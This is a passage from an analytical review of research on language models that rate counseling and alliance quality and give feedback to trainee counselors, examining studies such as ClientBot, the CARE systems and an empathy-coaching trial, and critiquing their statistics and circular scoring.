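Results for therapy skills range almost as widely. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a model's ratings of 11 CBT skills correlated with human ratings at 0.56 on average. That is close to human raters' reliability of 0.59 in the original study of the scale, although the two statistics are not strictly comparable. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Bhat, 2026) reports far higher agreement with the average of 16 human raters, at 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for CBT.

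There are good reasons to discount those two numbers. The 16 raters scored only ten transcripts for each therapy. Thirteen of them came from an online recruitment site, and only three were physicians with relevant experience. In most of the study, a language model played a novice, intermediate or expert therapist according to detailed instructions. The novice was deliberately clumsy, and such large differences in skill are much easier to grade than the differences between real counselors.

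The same evaluator correctly classified 91.7% of 133 counseling transcripts from a public collection as high or low quality. But 110 of the 133 were labeled high, so rating every transcript high would have been right 83% of the time. Going by the published figures, the evaluator rated five of the 23 low-quality sessions as high. The labels were based on the context of the original videos, such as whether they were meant to show good practice, not on expert ratings of the sessions.

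A model can also rank sessions well but grade too generously, which makes it of little use to a counselor who needs to hear about a weakness. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a model's scores ranked ten pairs of replies much as experts' scores did, but the model gave one chatbot's replies a near-perfect 6.65 where experts gave 5.30. When the largest model that Pillai and colleagues tested scored items before looking for evidence, it passed roughly 25 percentage points more of them than the experts' ratings justified.

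### Asking a language model about the alliance

Before large language models, researchers mostly estimated the alliance from a transcript by looking for patterns in the words. Ryu and colleagues, for example, found that clients gave lower alliance ratings to therapists who said "I" or "we" more often (correlations of about −.45). With only 28 sessions, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from −.1 to −.7. Even if the correlations are real, it would be rash to tell therapists to avoid "we". The researchers suggest that therapists may say it more when trying to repair a strained relationship.

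Researchers can ask a language model whether a client and counselor trust each other. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues was an early and unusually thorough attempt to do this. They set up a Chinese online counseling platform with nine professional counselors and 82 adult clients, none with severe symptoms, and collected 859 text-based sessions. Sessions lasted 50 minutes and contained about 76 messages on average. Most clients had several sessions with the same counselor, so the researchers could also study how relationships changed.

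The team used the observer's version of the WAI, with answers from 1 to 5. Its 12 questions are vague for anyone who has only a transcript, so they described what each score should look like. For mutual trust, a 5 means the client willingly shares very private matters and responds to the counselor's suggestions. A 1 means the client avoids important subjects or openly expresses distrust, and a 3 means the transcript contains no clear evidence either way. Raters started from a neutral 3, which was meant to keep them from giving nearly everyone a high score.

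Three annotators rated 79 of the sessions. One was a postdoctoral researcher in psychology with counseling experience, and the other two were specialists in language processing with some training in therapy. Li and colleagues call them experts, but they were not all experienced clinical supervisors.

The researchers tested four language models on the same sessions. Without guidelines, scores from the best model, GPT-4, had an average correlation of .39 with the human ratings. General guidelines made almost no difference, but detailed ones raised the correlation to .496. Asking GPT-4 to cite evidence from the conversation before scoring raised it slightly, to .502. The other two models that gave reasonably consistent answers improved a little more when asked to cite evidence, by about .02 each.

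GPT-4's agreement with the raters varied widely between questions. On whether client and counselor liked each other, its correlation with the raters was .01 without guidelines and only .31 at best. On four of the 12 questions, it did worse with detailed guidelines than with general ones. One of these was whether client and counselor agree on the steps to take. The published English guidelines describe the top score for that question as clear disagreement and a dissatisfied client, presumably because of a copying or translation error. A language model will follow such an instruction, though a person might notice the mistake.

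Disagreement among the human raters explains only part of the gap between .50 and a perfect correlation. Their average agreement was .69, so the highest correlation any software could be expected to reach with their ratings is about .83, the square root of .69. A more serious problem is that the 79 sessions came from only eight clients and four counselors. GPT-4 could have achieved a decent correlation by recognizing which pairs generally got on well, even if it couldn't tell which of their sessions had gone badly.

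### What GPT-4 found in the other sessions

Li and colleagues then had GPT-4 score the remaining 780 sessions. The alliance stayed the same or weakened during counseling in nearly half of the client–counselor pairs, and it improved by a full point or more in fewer than 3%. More experienced counselors did not reliably form stronger alliances. The researchers conclude that counselors struggle to deepen relationships without adequate feedback.

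This may be true, but the finding rests on GPT-4's own scores, and nobody checked whether those scores can detect growth. If GPT-4 misses gradual changes, a slowly strengthening relationship will look unchanged. Random errors would also make many small improvements look like declines. Even if the finding is correct, the study had no group of counselors who received feedback, so it cannot show that a lack of feedback was the reason.

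There is some evidence that the scores reflect something real. Before each session, clients reported how they were doing in life, and their answers correlated at about .3 with GPT-4's alliance score for the previous session. Studies that measured alliance with questionnaires found a similar correlation between alliance and outcome. However, clients who are doing well may also write more cheerful and cooperative messages, which could raise GPT-4's score even if the alliance is no stronger.

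Finally, the researchers tested the feedback with two counselors whom GPT-4 had rated poorly. The counselors read its explanations for ten sessions and rated the feedback from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The average ratings were 3.43 for helping them understand the alliance, 3.49 for suggesting what to work on, and 3.74 for their willingness to change their approach.

These ratings are only mildly favorable opinions, though Li and colleagues take them as a sign that the feedback is effective. The study did not examine whether counselors changed what they did afterwards or whether their clients felt better understood, and it did not compare the feedback with other feedback or with none. The counselors were also poorly placed to judge whether the explanations were right, since counselors' impressions of the alliance often differ from their clients'. They might well have rated a tactful but mistaken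 explanation higher than an accurate but unpleasant one.

### Predicting the client's own rating

The 2024 study compared GPT-4 with outside observers, but the client's view matters most. Some of the same researchers tried to estimate that view with the CARE alliance model, a language model that predicts how the client would answer the WAI. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 793 sessions from the same platform, all with the client's own answers.

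A score alone gives a model little to learn from, so the researchers added a written explanation for each of the 12 answers per session, 9,516 in all. GPT-4o drafted each explanation from the transcript and the client's actual score, and a licensed counseling supervisor corrected it. They then trained a fairly small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the scores and explanations, and tested it only on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

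The table compares the predictions with clients' ratings. The last two columns give the average squared error, where lower is better. The final column gives the approximate error, calculated from the spread of clients' ratings, of a program that ignores the transcript and gives every session the average rating.

| Part of the alliance | Counselors' correlation | GPT-4o's correlation | CARE's correlation | CARE's squared error | Error from guessing the average |
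|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | .30 | .43 | .52 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Tasks | .30 | .48 | .50 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Bond | .22 | .37 | .46 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The correlations are impressive for such a small model. The written explanations contributed to them, since the same model reached .45, .45 and .44 without the explanations. But the researchers picked the best version of each trained model using the same sessions they then tested it on, which somewhat inflates the results.

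Measured by squared error, CARE's scores for goals and tasks were barely closer to clients' ratings than the average rating would have been. The scores can still have a correlation of .5 with clients' ratings, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together. CARE's scores probably vary too much or are too high or too low overall. Developers could correct much of this by pulling each score toward the average, but a counselor who sees an uncorrected 2 out of 5 should not take the number literally.

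The counselors compared with CARE filled in their own version of the questionnaire and were not asked to predict the client's answers, so the comparison does not show that CARE can predict those answers better than counselors can. Shi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which interviewers estimated how patients had experienced a conversation. They analyzed 106 interviews with 38 hospital patients with depression, who rated how helpful the conversation was, how easy it was to share personal information and whether they felt better afterwards. The interviewers' estimates correlated at .37 with the patients' ratings, compared with .29 for the best software.

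Averaging an interviewer's estimate with a program's prediction worked better than using either alone, with a correlation of .40. This suggests that software could add to a counselor's judgment even when it is less accurate than the counselor. But the practical gain was small. On a scale of 0 to 100, the combined estimate was off by 14.2 points on average, compared with 15.7 for interviewers alone and 16.1 for guessing the average every time. Shi and colleagues studied general conversations rather than therapy, and their three questions cover only part of the alliance.

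They found that the interviewer's words predicted the patient's experience better than the patient's own words did. This is encouraging for feedback because, if the same holds in therapy, software could draw on what counselors control. But the result does not show that changing the interviewer's words would change how patients feel.

*Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* (2026), by an unrelated group, Li, Sun and colleagues, describes a program trained on alliance scores from Google's model Gemini rather than from clients. Matching Gemini's scores would show only that the program can imitate Gemini. Gemini's safety filters also blocked about 7% of the sessions, so the researchers used a different model to score those. In practice, such filters could block the conversations about suicide or abuse for which counselors most need feedback.

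### The polite client again

Li, Wang and colleagues describe two cases in which CARE was badly wrong. In one, the client turned up ten minutes late, apologized for having fallen asleep and thanked the counselor for waiting. CARE treated the friendly exchange as evidence of mutual respect and estimated the bond at 4.25 out of 5, but the client had rated it 1.25.

In the other case, the client said early on that counseling had helped, then gave shorter and shorter replies and stopped engaging. CARE relied on the early compliment and estimated agreement on tasks at 4, but the client had given the lowest possible score. In both cases the model gave more weight to the client's words than to their behavior. A counselor could easily make the same mistake, so the feedback would fail when the counselor needed it.

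CARE's explanations do not solve this problem. Experts rated them highly for faithfulness to the conversation, but the explanation in the first case also described events that really happened. The clients never explained their scores, so the model learned reasons that GPT-4o and the supervisors judged plausible. Newer and larger models may be better at detecting when a client withdraws, but they too are limited to what is in the transcript.

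### One session and many sessions

The best correlations between the software's scores and alliance ratings are around .5, whether the ratings come from observers or clients. At that level, the scores account for a quarter of the variation in the ratings. For a single session, the typical error in predicting the rating is the square root of 1 − 0.25, or about 0.87, times what it would be without the software's score, so the range of likely ratings is only about 13% narrower.

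Suppose that clients' ratings average 3.9 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, roughly as they did for goals in the CARE data. If the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true on a scale that stops at 5, about two-thirds fall between 2.9 and 4.9. If the software scores a session one standard deviation below its average score, the best estimate of the client's rating falls to 3.4. The two-thirds range becomes 2.5 to 4.3, so the client may have been quite unhappy with the session or happier than most.

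The same problem arises if a counselor wants to know only which sessions went badly. If the software flags the lowest-scoring tenth of sessions, about a third of those will be among the tenth that clients rated worst, compared with a tenth if sessions were picked at random. That may be good enough to help a supervisor decide which recordings to watch, but the software would still miss about two-thirds of the worst sessions.

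Averages are more reliable than single scores because random errors partly cancel out. If a counselor has 50 sessions with 50 different clients, the typical error in the average is 0.87 divided by the square root of 50, or about 0.12 points, which is small enough to identify a counselor whose alliances are consistently weak. Researchers can also use averages to look for patterns across many sessions, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did with model ratings of empathy and rapport in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*.

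Errors cancel only if they are independent, though, and the software often makes similar errors across sessions with the same client. If it misreads a polite client once, it will probably do so every week. In the extreme case where it makes the same error in every session with a given client, an average over 50 sessions with five clients is no more accurate than an average over five sessions, one with each client, and the typical error is about 0.39 points. Errors that depend on the counselor do not cancel either. If speech recognition often mishears a counselor's accent, collecting more of that counselor's sessions will not correct the resulting error.

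A general tendency to score too generously is easier to deal with. It does not matter when a clinic compares two counselors whose scores the software inflates equally. If a clinic needs the true level, experts can rate a sample of sessions, and the clinic can adjust the software's average by the typical difference between the experts' scores and the software's. Pillai and colleagues used a method of this kind to correct their averages, though it cannot identify which individual scores were wrong.

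Software scores could also make trials of feedback cheaper, because researchers would no longer need clients to fill in questionnaires. But a score that correlates at .5 with clients' ratings may show only half of a real improvement. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations in the alliance would then appear as 0.1, and a simple trial would need about 1,600 clients in each group, instead of 400, to detect it. Scores could also rise without any improvement in the alliance if counselors learned to use phrases the software scores highly. Trials that aim to improve the alliance therefore still need clients' own ratings.

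## Experiments with simulated clients and written exchanges

In most of the experiments so far, counselors respond to a simulated client, a language model that plays a client. Novices can then practice without harming anyone, every participant can face the same problem, and software can score the transcripts within minutes. These experiments can show whether feedback changes what counselors say, but they don't test the alliance, because a simulated client has no experience of being understood.

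### ClientBot

In *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019) reported an early experiment with a simulated client. It ran on two small neural networks, both trained on 2,354 therapy transcripts; one was also trained on film dialogue. By today's standards it was a poor client. It answered "I don't know" so often that the researchers had to suppress the phrase, and they also blocked it from saying "I love you". Most participants (73%) found it tedious to talk to.

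The feedback was also simple. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labeled each reply as an open question, a closed question, a reflection or something else. If participants weren't using the skill they were supposed to practice, ClientBot prompted them to use it more and showed a stock example. It could not suggest a reflection that fitted what the client had just said.

The 151 participants, who had no training in counseling, all read a short lesson on open questions and reflections and then practiced for about 20 minutes. The researchers randomly chose which of them would receive feedback. While practicing reflections, people with feedback used them in 21.4% of their replies, compared with 11.2% for the others. In the last five minutes, with the feedback switched off, the figures were 14.1% and 8.0%. Tanana and colleagues correctly describe these differences as 91%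 and 76% more reflections, but da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) caution in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, a review of 73 sources, that the percentages measure one specific behavior and not overall competence.

People who received feedback also asked more open questions while practicing them (30.4%, versus 22.4% without feedback), but the difference had disappeared by the final test. Tanana and colleagues suggest that open questions are easy enough to learn from a short lesson, because a person can form one by starting with "how" or "what". A reflection, by contrast, requires listening to the client and putting what they meant into words.

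The result looks a little less impressive beside the scores from before the training. The feedback group used one of the two skills in 32.4% of replies before the training and 32.5% at the end, so they had swapped some of their open questions for reflections. The other group fell from 34.1% to 24.7%, perhaps because people were losing interest in a tedious client. Feedback did teach people to reflect more, but its advantage for the two skills combined came from preventing a decline.

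If a simulated client gives fuller answers to good replies, the next good reply becomes easier, which could exaggerate a small difference between the groups. To avoid this, the researchers also asked everyone to respond to the same five written client statements after the session. Reflections made up 34.6% of replies in the feedback group and 18.2% in the other group, an effect size of 0.58. Because everyone responded to the same statements, the simulated client's answers could not have caused this difference, but the classifier that had provided the feedback also scored the replies.

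### How the CARE training system produces feedback

The CARE training system, developed at Stanford and unrelated to the CARE alliance model, uses large language models to simulate clients and give feedback. The simulated clients run on GPT-4o and follow instructions that experienced counselors helped to write. For example, the client should reply in at most three sentences, be skeptical of advice and not be too good at recognizing their own problems.

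The feedback comes from a model that Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*. They first asked senior supervisors, each with over 20 years of experience, to comment on a transcript as they would for a novice. The model's feedback follows the structure of those comments. It indicates whether each reply is appropriate and can praise particular skills. If a reply needs work, the feedback also describes what the counselor should aim for at that point, lists the skills to improve, and gives an alternative reply. It covers eight skills, including empathy, reflections, questions and suggestions.

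In one practice chat, a participant asked the client, "Have [your parents] seen your efforts...?", which the client could have answered with yes or no. The suggested alternative, beginning "Can you tell me more about how you have been trying", invited the client to describe those efforts. The participant liked it because it seemed likely to make the client think more. ClientBot could have prompted the participant to ask more open questions, but it couldn't have written the alternative question.

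Chaszczewicz and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, to give feedback, using comments on 400 emotional support conversations between online workers. GPT-4 drafted the comments, and two mental health professionals corrected them.

The researchers then used the model's own estimates to improve its feedback. The model produced several versions of its feedback on the same reply, each suggesting a different alternative reply. The researchers put each alternative into the conversation in place of the original and had the model estimate how likely it was to be appropriate. They trained the model to favor the feedback with the highest-scoring alternative over the feedback with the lowest. When experts compared such pairs, they preferred the higher-scoring version 63% of the time and the lower-scoring one 8% of the time, with no preference in the rest.

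This procedure was mainly meant to prevent very bad advice. Experts' average rating of the worst 1% of the feedback rose from 2.61 to 3.16 out of 5. In a separate test on 20 conversations, experts agreed in 90% of cases that the feedback would help train novices, although they rated it slightly below comments that GPT-4 and the professionals had written together (4.10 against 4.35). Experts mostly approved of the feedback, but these ratings don't measure whether anyone learns from it.

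### Practice with and without feedback

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from simulated practice and feedback. They recruited 94 novices in the United States and Britain who had some background in psychology, counseling, social work or nursing but less than a year of counseling-related experience. Each took part in one 75-minute online session.

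After a five-minute tutorial, participants chatted for ten minutes with a simulated man who felt abandoned by his family after the holidays. For the next 20 minutes they practiced with a hostile veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to be reunited with his children. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could read feedback on their replies during this chat, and the experimenter reminded them to do so. Finally, everyone chatted with Jane, a withdrawn young woman with low self-esteem, for ten minutes without feedback.

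Four classifiers then measured the shares of each participant's replies in the first and last chats that showed strong empathy, strong reflections and strong questions, and the share that contained an unsuitable suggestion. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with effect sizes in brackets and asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Share of replies with | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
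|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52)* | +5.4 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.72)* |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32)* | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36)* | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Unsuitable suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39)* | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Reflections and questions improved significantly in the group that received feedback but not in the group that didn't. For both skills, however, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, so these results don't show that feedback caused the improvement. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 47 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

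Louie and colleagues note that reflections and questions improved about as much as they did in a study of human supervision for role-plays, where effect sizes ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. That is encouraging, but both sets of figures describe change over time, which can have causes other than feedback. In Louie and colleagues' experiment, everyone met the three clients in the same order, so some of the change may reflect the difference between talking to the lonely man and talking to Jane.

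The effect on empathy is much more convincing. Both groups met the same clients, so their order cannot explain the gap of 0.72 between the groups, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Another experiment, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), also found that personalized feedback from an AI coach improved empathic communication. But in the Stanford study, almost two-thirds of the gap came from the decline in the group that practiced alone, and the feedback group's improvement in empathy was not statistically significant.

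### Why practice alone reduced empathy

It is surprising that 20 minutes of practice made people less empathic, and Louie and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that participants learned from the simulated clients' reactions. The clients resisted suggestions, as instructed, so participants made fewer unsuitable ones whether or not they received feedback. But the clients did not respond differently to empathic replies, so participants who saw no feedback had little reason to keep giving them.

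The other explanation is that Jane revealed less of what she felt than the first client did. Participants may have asked her for information because she gave them less emotion to respond to. In that case they hadn't lost any skill and might have been as empathic as before with a more open client.

Either way, the fall in empathy may have had more to do with the simulated clients than with practice in general. Real people often respond to empathy, for instance by opening up. If the simulated clients had done so too, participants might have kept up their empathy without feedback, and the gap between the groups might have been much smaller. The largest benefit in the study may therefore have come from feedback compensating for a flaw in the practice. This would still be useful to anyone who trains with simulated clients, but it is weaker evidence that feedback would help a counselor who sees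 real ones.

Louie and colleagues had no group that trained without AI, partly because the chats before and after the training were also practice with a simulated client. The study therefore shows that practice with feedback is better for empathy than practice without it, but not that practice with feedback is better than reading a textbook chapter or practicing with a classmate.

Participants' written and spoken accounts of their own approach are consistent with the idea that feedback changed their aims. After the last chat, 52% of the feedback group mentioned open-ended questions as something they had done well, compared with 24% of those who practiced alone. Only 14% of the feedback group mentioned suggestions, compared with 48% of those who practiced alone. One participant who had practiced alone explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing, and nowhere to go." However, according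 to the classifiers, unsuitable suggestions fell equally in both groups. People who practiced alone may have kept giving advice but worded it more carefully, or the feedback group may only have learned which skills they were supposed to mention.

### Confidence is a poor guide to skill

Participants also rated their confidence in their skills from 0 to 7. Those who practiced alone became 0.36 points more confident in listening, reflecting and asking questions (an effect size of 0.44), even though their empathy had fallen and their reflections and questions had not reliably improved. The feedback group's confidence in these skills rose by only 0.13 points, which was not significant. The difference between the groups was not significant either, though reading about one's mistakes may limit gains in confidence.

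Participants' confidence generally matched their performance poorly. The lowest-scoring quarter overrated themselves the most, especially in giving suggestions, and the highest scorers tended to underrate themselves. Some of this would happen even if everyone judged their own ability perfectly, because the classifiers make mistakes. The lowest-scoring quarter will include some people whose scores are too low, and they will look overconfident.

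Still, a rise in confidence is weak evidence of learning. da Silva and colleagues cite a trial in which therapists' confidence increased but was unrelated to independent ratings of their competence. Confidence is easy to measure, and researchers often rely on it. *First, Do No Harm* (2025), for example, presents novices' increased confidence after practice with a virtual client as encouraging evidence for another automated supervisor. How much people like the feedback is no better a guide to learning. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, a classroom trial of the CARE training system, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) found that after receiving the kind of feedback they had rated most useful, students asked fewer strong questions in the next session.

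### Replying to a client who resists

The CARE training system gives feedback on general listening skills. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on moments when the client opposes what the counselor is trying to do, which puts the alliance at risk. Some of them had worked on the 2024 study that used GPT-4 to score the alliance.

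In one of their examples, the counselor says the client still finds it hard to let go of negative feelings toward their mother. The client rejects this, saying they wouldn't feel this way if their mother acted "more like a normal person". A weak reply is "Maybe it's just her way. What you should do is to let it go." In a much stronger reply, the counselor says "It sounds like more than anger", suggests that the client is deeply disappointed, and asks whether they want to talk about it.

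Working with clinical supervisors, the researchers identified four dimensions of a good reply:

- Respect for autonomy means leaving the client free to reach their own conclusions. "What you should do" fails on this count.
- Stance alignment means taking the client's point of view seriously. The weak reply sides with the mother.
- Emotional resonance means recognizing the feeling behind the words, as the stronger reply does when it mentions disappointment.
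- Conversational orientation means leading toward something worth exploring, so that the conversation does not stall or become an argument.

A reply can express each dimension strongly, weakly or not at all. Five licensed counselors, each with over ten years of practice, rated 3,836 replies from real text-based counseling in China and explained their ratings. Two of them rated each reply independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between raters was good (0.74 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

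Only 7% of the licensed counselors' replies showed strong emotional resonance, and 41% gave the conversation no useful direction. If these ratings are fair, even qualified counselors have a lot to gain from feedback on both.

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, the small model on which the CARE alliance model is also based, to rate replies and explain its ratings. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the "strong" level, precision is the share of the model's "strong" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly strong replies that the model labels "strong". F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for the three levels.

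Average F1 is a better measure than the percentage of correct answers because most replies are "weak". On respect for autonomy, a program that labeled every reply "weak" would be right 72% of the time but useless to a counselor, and its average F1 would be only 28%.

The trained model reached an F1 of 77% to 81% on the four dimensions. The best general-purpose model on each dimension, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 45% to 59%. Training on the counselors' explanations as well as their ratings added 4 to 8 points. But the comparison favors the trained model, because the general models received no examples and both date from 2024. Current ones may do much better. As with the CARE alliance model, the test data were also used to select the final version, which probably raises its scores slightly.

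In a test of the feedback, 43 novice counselors each wrote replies to ten resistant clients and then revised them. Before revising, 22 counselors saw the model's scores and explanations, while the other 21 received no feedback. The model that gave the feedback also rated both versions of every reply.

The two groups started at about the same level, and the feedback group improved significantly more on all four dimensions. The paper charts the average scores but gives no effect sizes, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Counselors rated the feedback 4.38 out of 5 for making them aware of what to improve, and 3.86 for making them more confident with resistant clients. Several asked for sample replies, which the CARE training system provides and this model does not.

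The experiment shows that counselors can understand the feedback and act on it, which is a good result for a small model. It doesn't show that they learned anything, because that would require testing them on new exchanges. The counselors also didn't have a client waiting for an answer, as they would in a session.

### The circularity objection

Software did the scoring in all three experiments. In their review, da Silva and colleagues point out that when a system both trains and scores people, part of the improvement may reflect alignment with that system's criteria. For example, if a program tends to overrate replies beginning with "It sounds like", its feedback will encourage counselors to use the phrase, and they will score higher on the next test even if no client would feel better understood.

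Scoring errors have this effect when the feedback contains the same errors, because only the people who received feedback have had a chance to learn them. Random classifier errors are equally common in both groups and usually make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

The resistance experiment's result is the most open to doubt, because the same model wrote the feedback and rated the revised replies. Counselors could also see the model's ratings of their first attempts. Counselors who made only the changes the feedback suggested would score higher whether or not those changes were good. The model's ratings usually match those of experienced counselors, so many of the changes probably were good, but the experiment cannot show how many.

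ClientBot has a milder form of the same problem, since one classifier provided both the feedback and the scores. But whether a reply is a reflection is fairly objective, and on the skills that mattered, the classifier agreed with human coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other. So participants probably did use more reflections, but the classifier only counted them and did not assess their quality.

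In the Stanford study, the classifiers that scored the chats were only partly independent of the feedback model. They were separate programs, but the researchers trained both on the same comments, which GPT-4 had drafted and two professionals had corrected. If those comments rate a certain way of expressing empathy too highly, the feedback will recommend it and the classifiers will give it high scores. The researchers also trained the feedback model to favor alternative replies that it had scored highly itself, which could have strengthened any such preference.

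Louie and colleagues checked the classifiers against labels that three counseling experts gave to 370 replies from ten of the participants. On a set that combined these replies with others from different conversations, the empathy classifier was right 81% of the time, which is respectable given that the experts agreed with one another on 79% of replies. It was worse at finding strong reflections, with an F1 of 56%. The researchers also used these replies to tune the classifiers, so the figures may be slightly too high. More importantly, the ten participants included only five from each group, which is too few to tell whether the classifiers' errors favored people who had received feedback.

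Circularity cannot explain everything in that study. People who practiced alone never saw the feedback before the last chat, so they could not have learned what kinds of replies it recommends, and their empathy scores still fell. The feedback group had to write new replies to a new client, with no suggestions to copy. Circularity might explain some of the 0.72 gap, but probably not all of it.

Better classifiers would not resolve a broader disagreement about how to counsel clients. The simulated clients resisted advice, the feedback discouraged premature advice, and the classifiers counted unsuitable suggestions as a fault. These choices reflect a well-established approach in which the counselor mainly listens and helps clients find their own answers, but it doesn't suit every situation. One participant with experience of addiction work thought the focus should shift to the veteran's family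 and would have called child protection services, while the feedback kept recommending empathy. If that participant was right, a reply with a lower empathy score could have been better.

### Blind raters and a delayed test

Human ratings are still circular if the raters also wrote the feedback, as in Weck's trial. Raters should have had no part in the feedback, and they should see the transcripts in random order, without knowing which group a participant was in or whether a chat came before or after the training.

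Having blind raters score the replies would take less work than one might expect. The 43 counselors in the resistance experiment wrote 860 replies in total, counting both versions. Experienced counselors had already labeled more than four times as many to train Li and colleagues' model. In the Stanford study, the ten participants whose chats the experts labeled wrote an average of 37 replies each. At that rate, all 94 participants would have written about 3,500. Blind raters could also judge whether a whole conversation went well, which classifiers that score one reply at a time cannot do.

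If blind raters found the same gap in empathy, the circularity objection would mostly no longer apply to that study. If the gap were half as large, researchers would know how much to discount similar results in other studies.

All three experiments took their last measurement in the same session as the training, so they did not test whether people remember what they learned. There are signs that the effect may fade quickly. With ClientBot, the feedback group's share of reflections fell from 21.4% while they were practicing them to 14.1% in the final five minutes, even though they had just been told to show their best listening skills. Tanana and colleagues recommend testing people again after a week or more, since training that improves performance on the day may do much less for retention or for work with real clients.

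In the delayed test, participants should meet someone new and receive no reminder of the skills they practiced. An actor who opened up in response to empathy would be a better client than current simulations, because participants would have the same reason to be empathic as they do with real people. A group that trained without AI should also take the test.

Automated feedback could still be worth having even if its benefit faded within weeks. A workshop that people forget after a month is mostly a waste of their time, but software can comment on every session for as long as a counselor works. The feedback would then serve as a regular reminder, and researchers would need to test it on counselors who receive it week after week.

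## Which kinds of feedback change behaviour

The experiments with simulated clients mostly compared feedback with no feedback, but the feedback ranged from a prompt to use more reflections to a rewritten reply with reasons. Anyone building or choosing a system needs to know which of these features change counselors' behaviour.

### Content, timing and source

Suppose a client says that her sister has offered to take the children at weekends, but that accepting would prove she can't cope. The counselor answers, "That's a kind offer. You should take it." Feedback to this counselor could contain any of the following:

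- A score, such as 1 out of 5 for empathy.
- An explanation, for example that the client had just described feeling like a failure and the reply dealt only with childcare.
- A suggested rewording, such as "It sounds as if saying yes would feel like giving up on them."
- A forecast of the client's progress, such as a warning that her distress is falling more slowly than expected.

Unlike the other kinds of feedback, a forecast is about the client rather than the counselor's reply. Clinics are the main users of forecasts because they see real clients.

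Timing matters too. A rewording that appears while the counselor is still typing can help this client. After the session, it is too late to change the advice the client was given, but the counselor has time to think about why the reply was poor. Help during the conversation is practical mainly in text-based counseling, since a therapist facing a client can hardly stop to read a screen.

Feedback can come from software, a peer or an instructor. A fellow student who played the client can report feelings that a transcript doesn't record, such as "I felt told off." An instructor may have noticed that this counselor hurries toward solutions with every client. Software can do neither unless its developers build in something similar, but it can give feedback on every reply in every session.

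### Explaining what the reply was for

The feedback model in the CARE training system combines an explanation with a suggested rewording. When Chaszczewicz and colleagues designed it with senior supervisors, the supervisors explained what the counselor should have been trying to achieve at that moment before suggesting other words.

In the example, the model might mark "You should take it" as needing improvement. It would then infer a goal for this point in the conversation, perhaps to understand why accepting help feels like failure. Finally, it would identify the weak skills, here empathy and suggestions, and offer another reply that serves the goal.

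The feedback designed by Chaszczewicz and colleagues explains in words what the counselor should be aiming for, which none of the nine earlier lines of work they list on judging or improving supportive replies did. Most of those produced scores, and several suggested replies. Explaining the goal is useful because a suggested rewording fits one moment with one client, but a counselor who understands its purpose can apply the idea to the next client. The researchers cite evidence from education that explanations help people transfer what they learn better than correct answers alone do.

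The model was better at describing goals than at writing replies that met them. Experts rated its goal descriptions almost as highly as those that GPT-4 and two professionals wrote together (4.30 versus 4.43 out of 5), but rated its alternative replies significantly lower than the reference replies (4.03 versus 4.38). In one bad case, the model described the right goal but called a poor reply generally good, and its alternative repeated the same mistakes. The model also gives every trainee feedback the same way, while the supervisors said they adjust theirs to the person so that the trainee can take it in.

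No experiment has tested whether the goal statement adds anything. In the study of 94 novices, the feedback group received all the parts together, and Li and colleagues also gave their counselors scores and explanations together. The closest evidence is a further analysis by Louie and colleagues, who found that novices who saw more strongly empathic alternatives were more empathic afterwards. They found no such pattern for reflections or questions. The empathy result is only a correlation, because the alternatives that novices saw depended on what they had written.

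### Personal feedback compared with a short lesson

The largest comparison of different kinds of training is *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*. Its 968 participants were American adults, not counselors. They came from an online recruitment site, and their mix of age, sex and ethnicity was similar to the country's.

Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes with a language model that played someone in trouble. The troubles were a lost job, a missed promotion, unappreciated work, a parent's cancer and a parent's death, and participants met them in random order. The first conversation served as a baseline. After that, the researchers compared four randomly assigned groups:

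- The control group went straight on to the next conversation.
- The video group watched two clips, 57 and 35 seconds long, in which a communication expert gave general advice.
- The coaching group received about 120 words of written feedback from an AI coach that had read their conversation, and could ask it questions.
- The last group received both the videos and the coaching.

A language model then scored six behaviors, three to encourage and three to avoid. The table shows how much more each group changed than the control group, in standard deviations. A minus sign means less of the behavior, which is an improvement in the last three rows.

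| Behavior | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the other person to say more | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Showing understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
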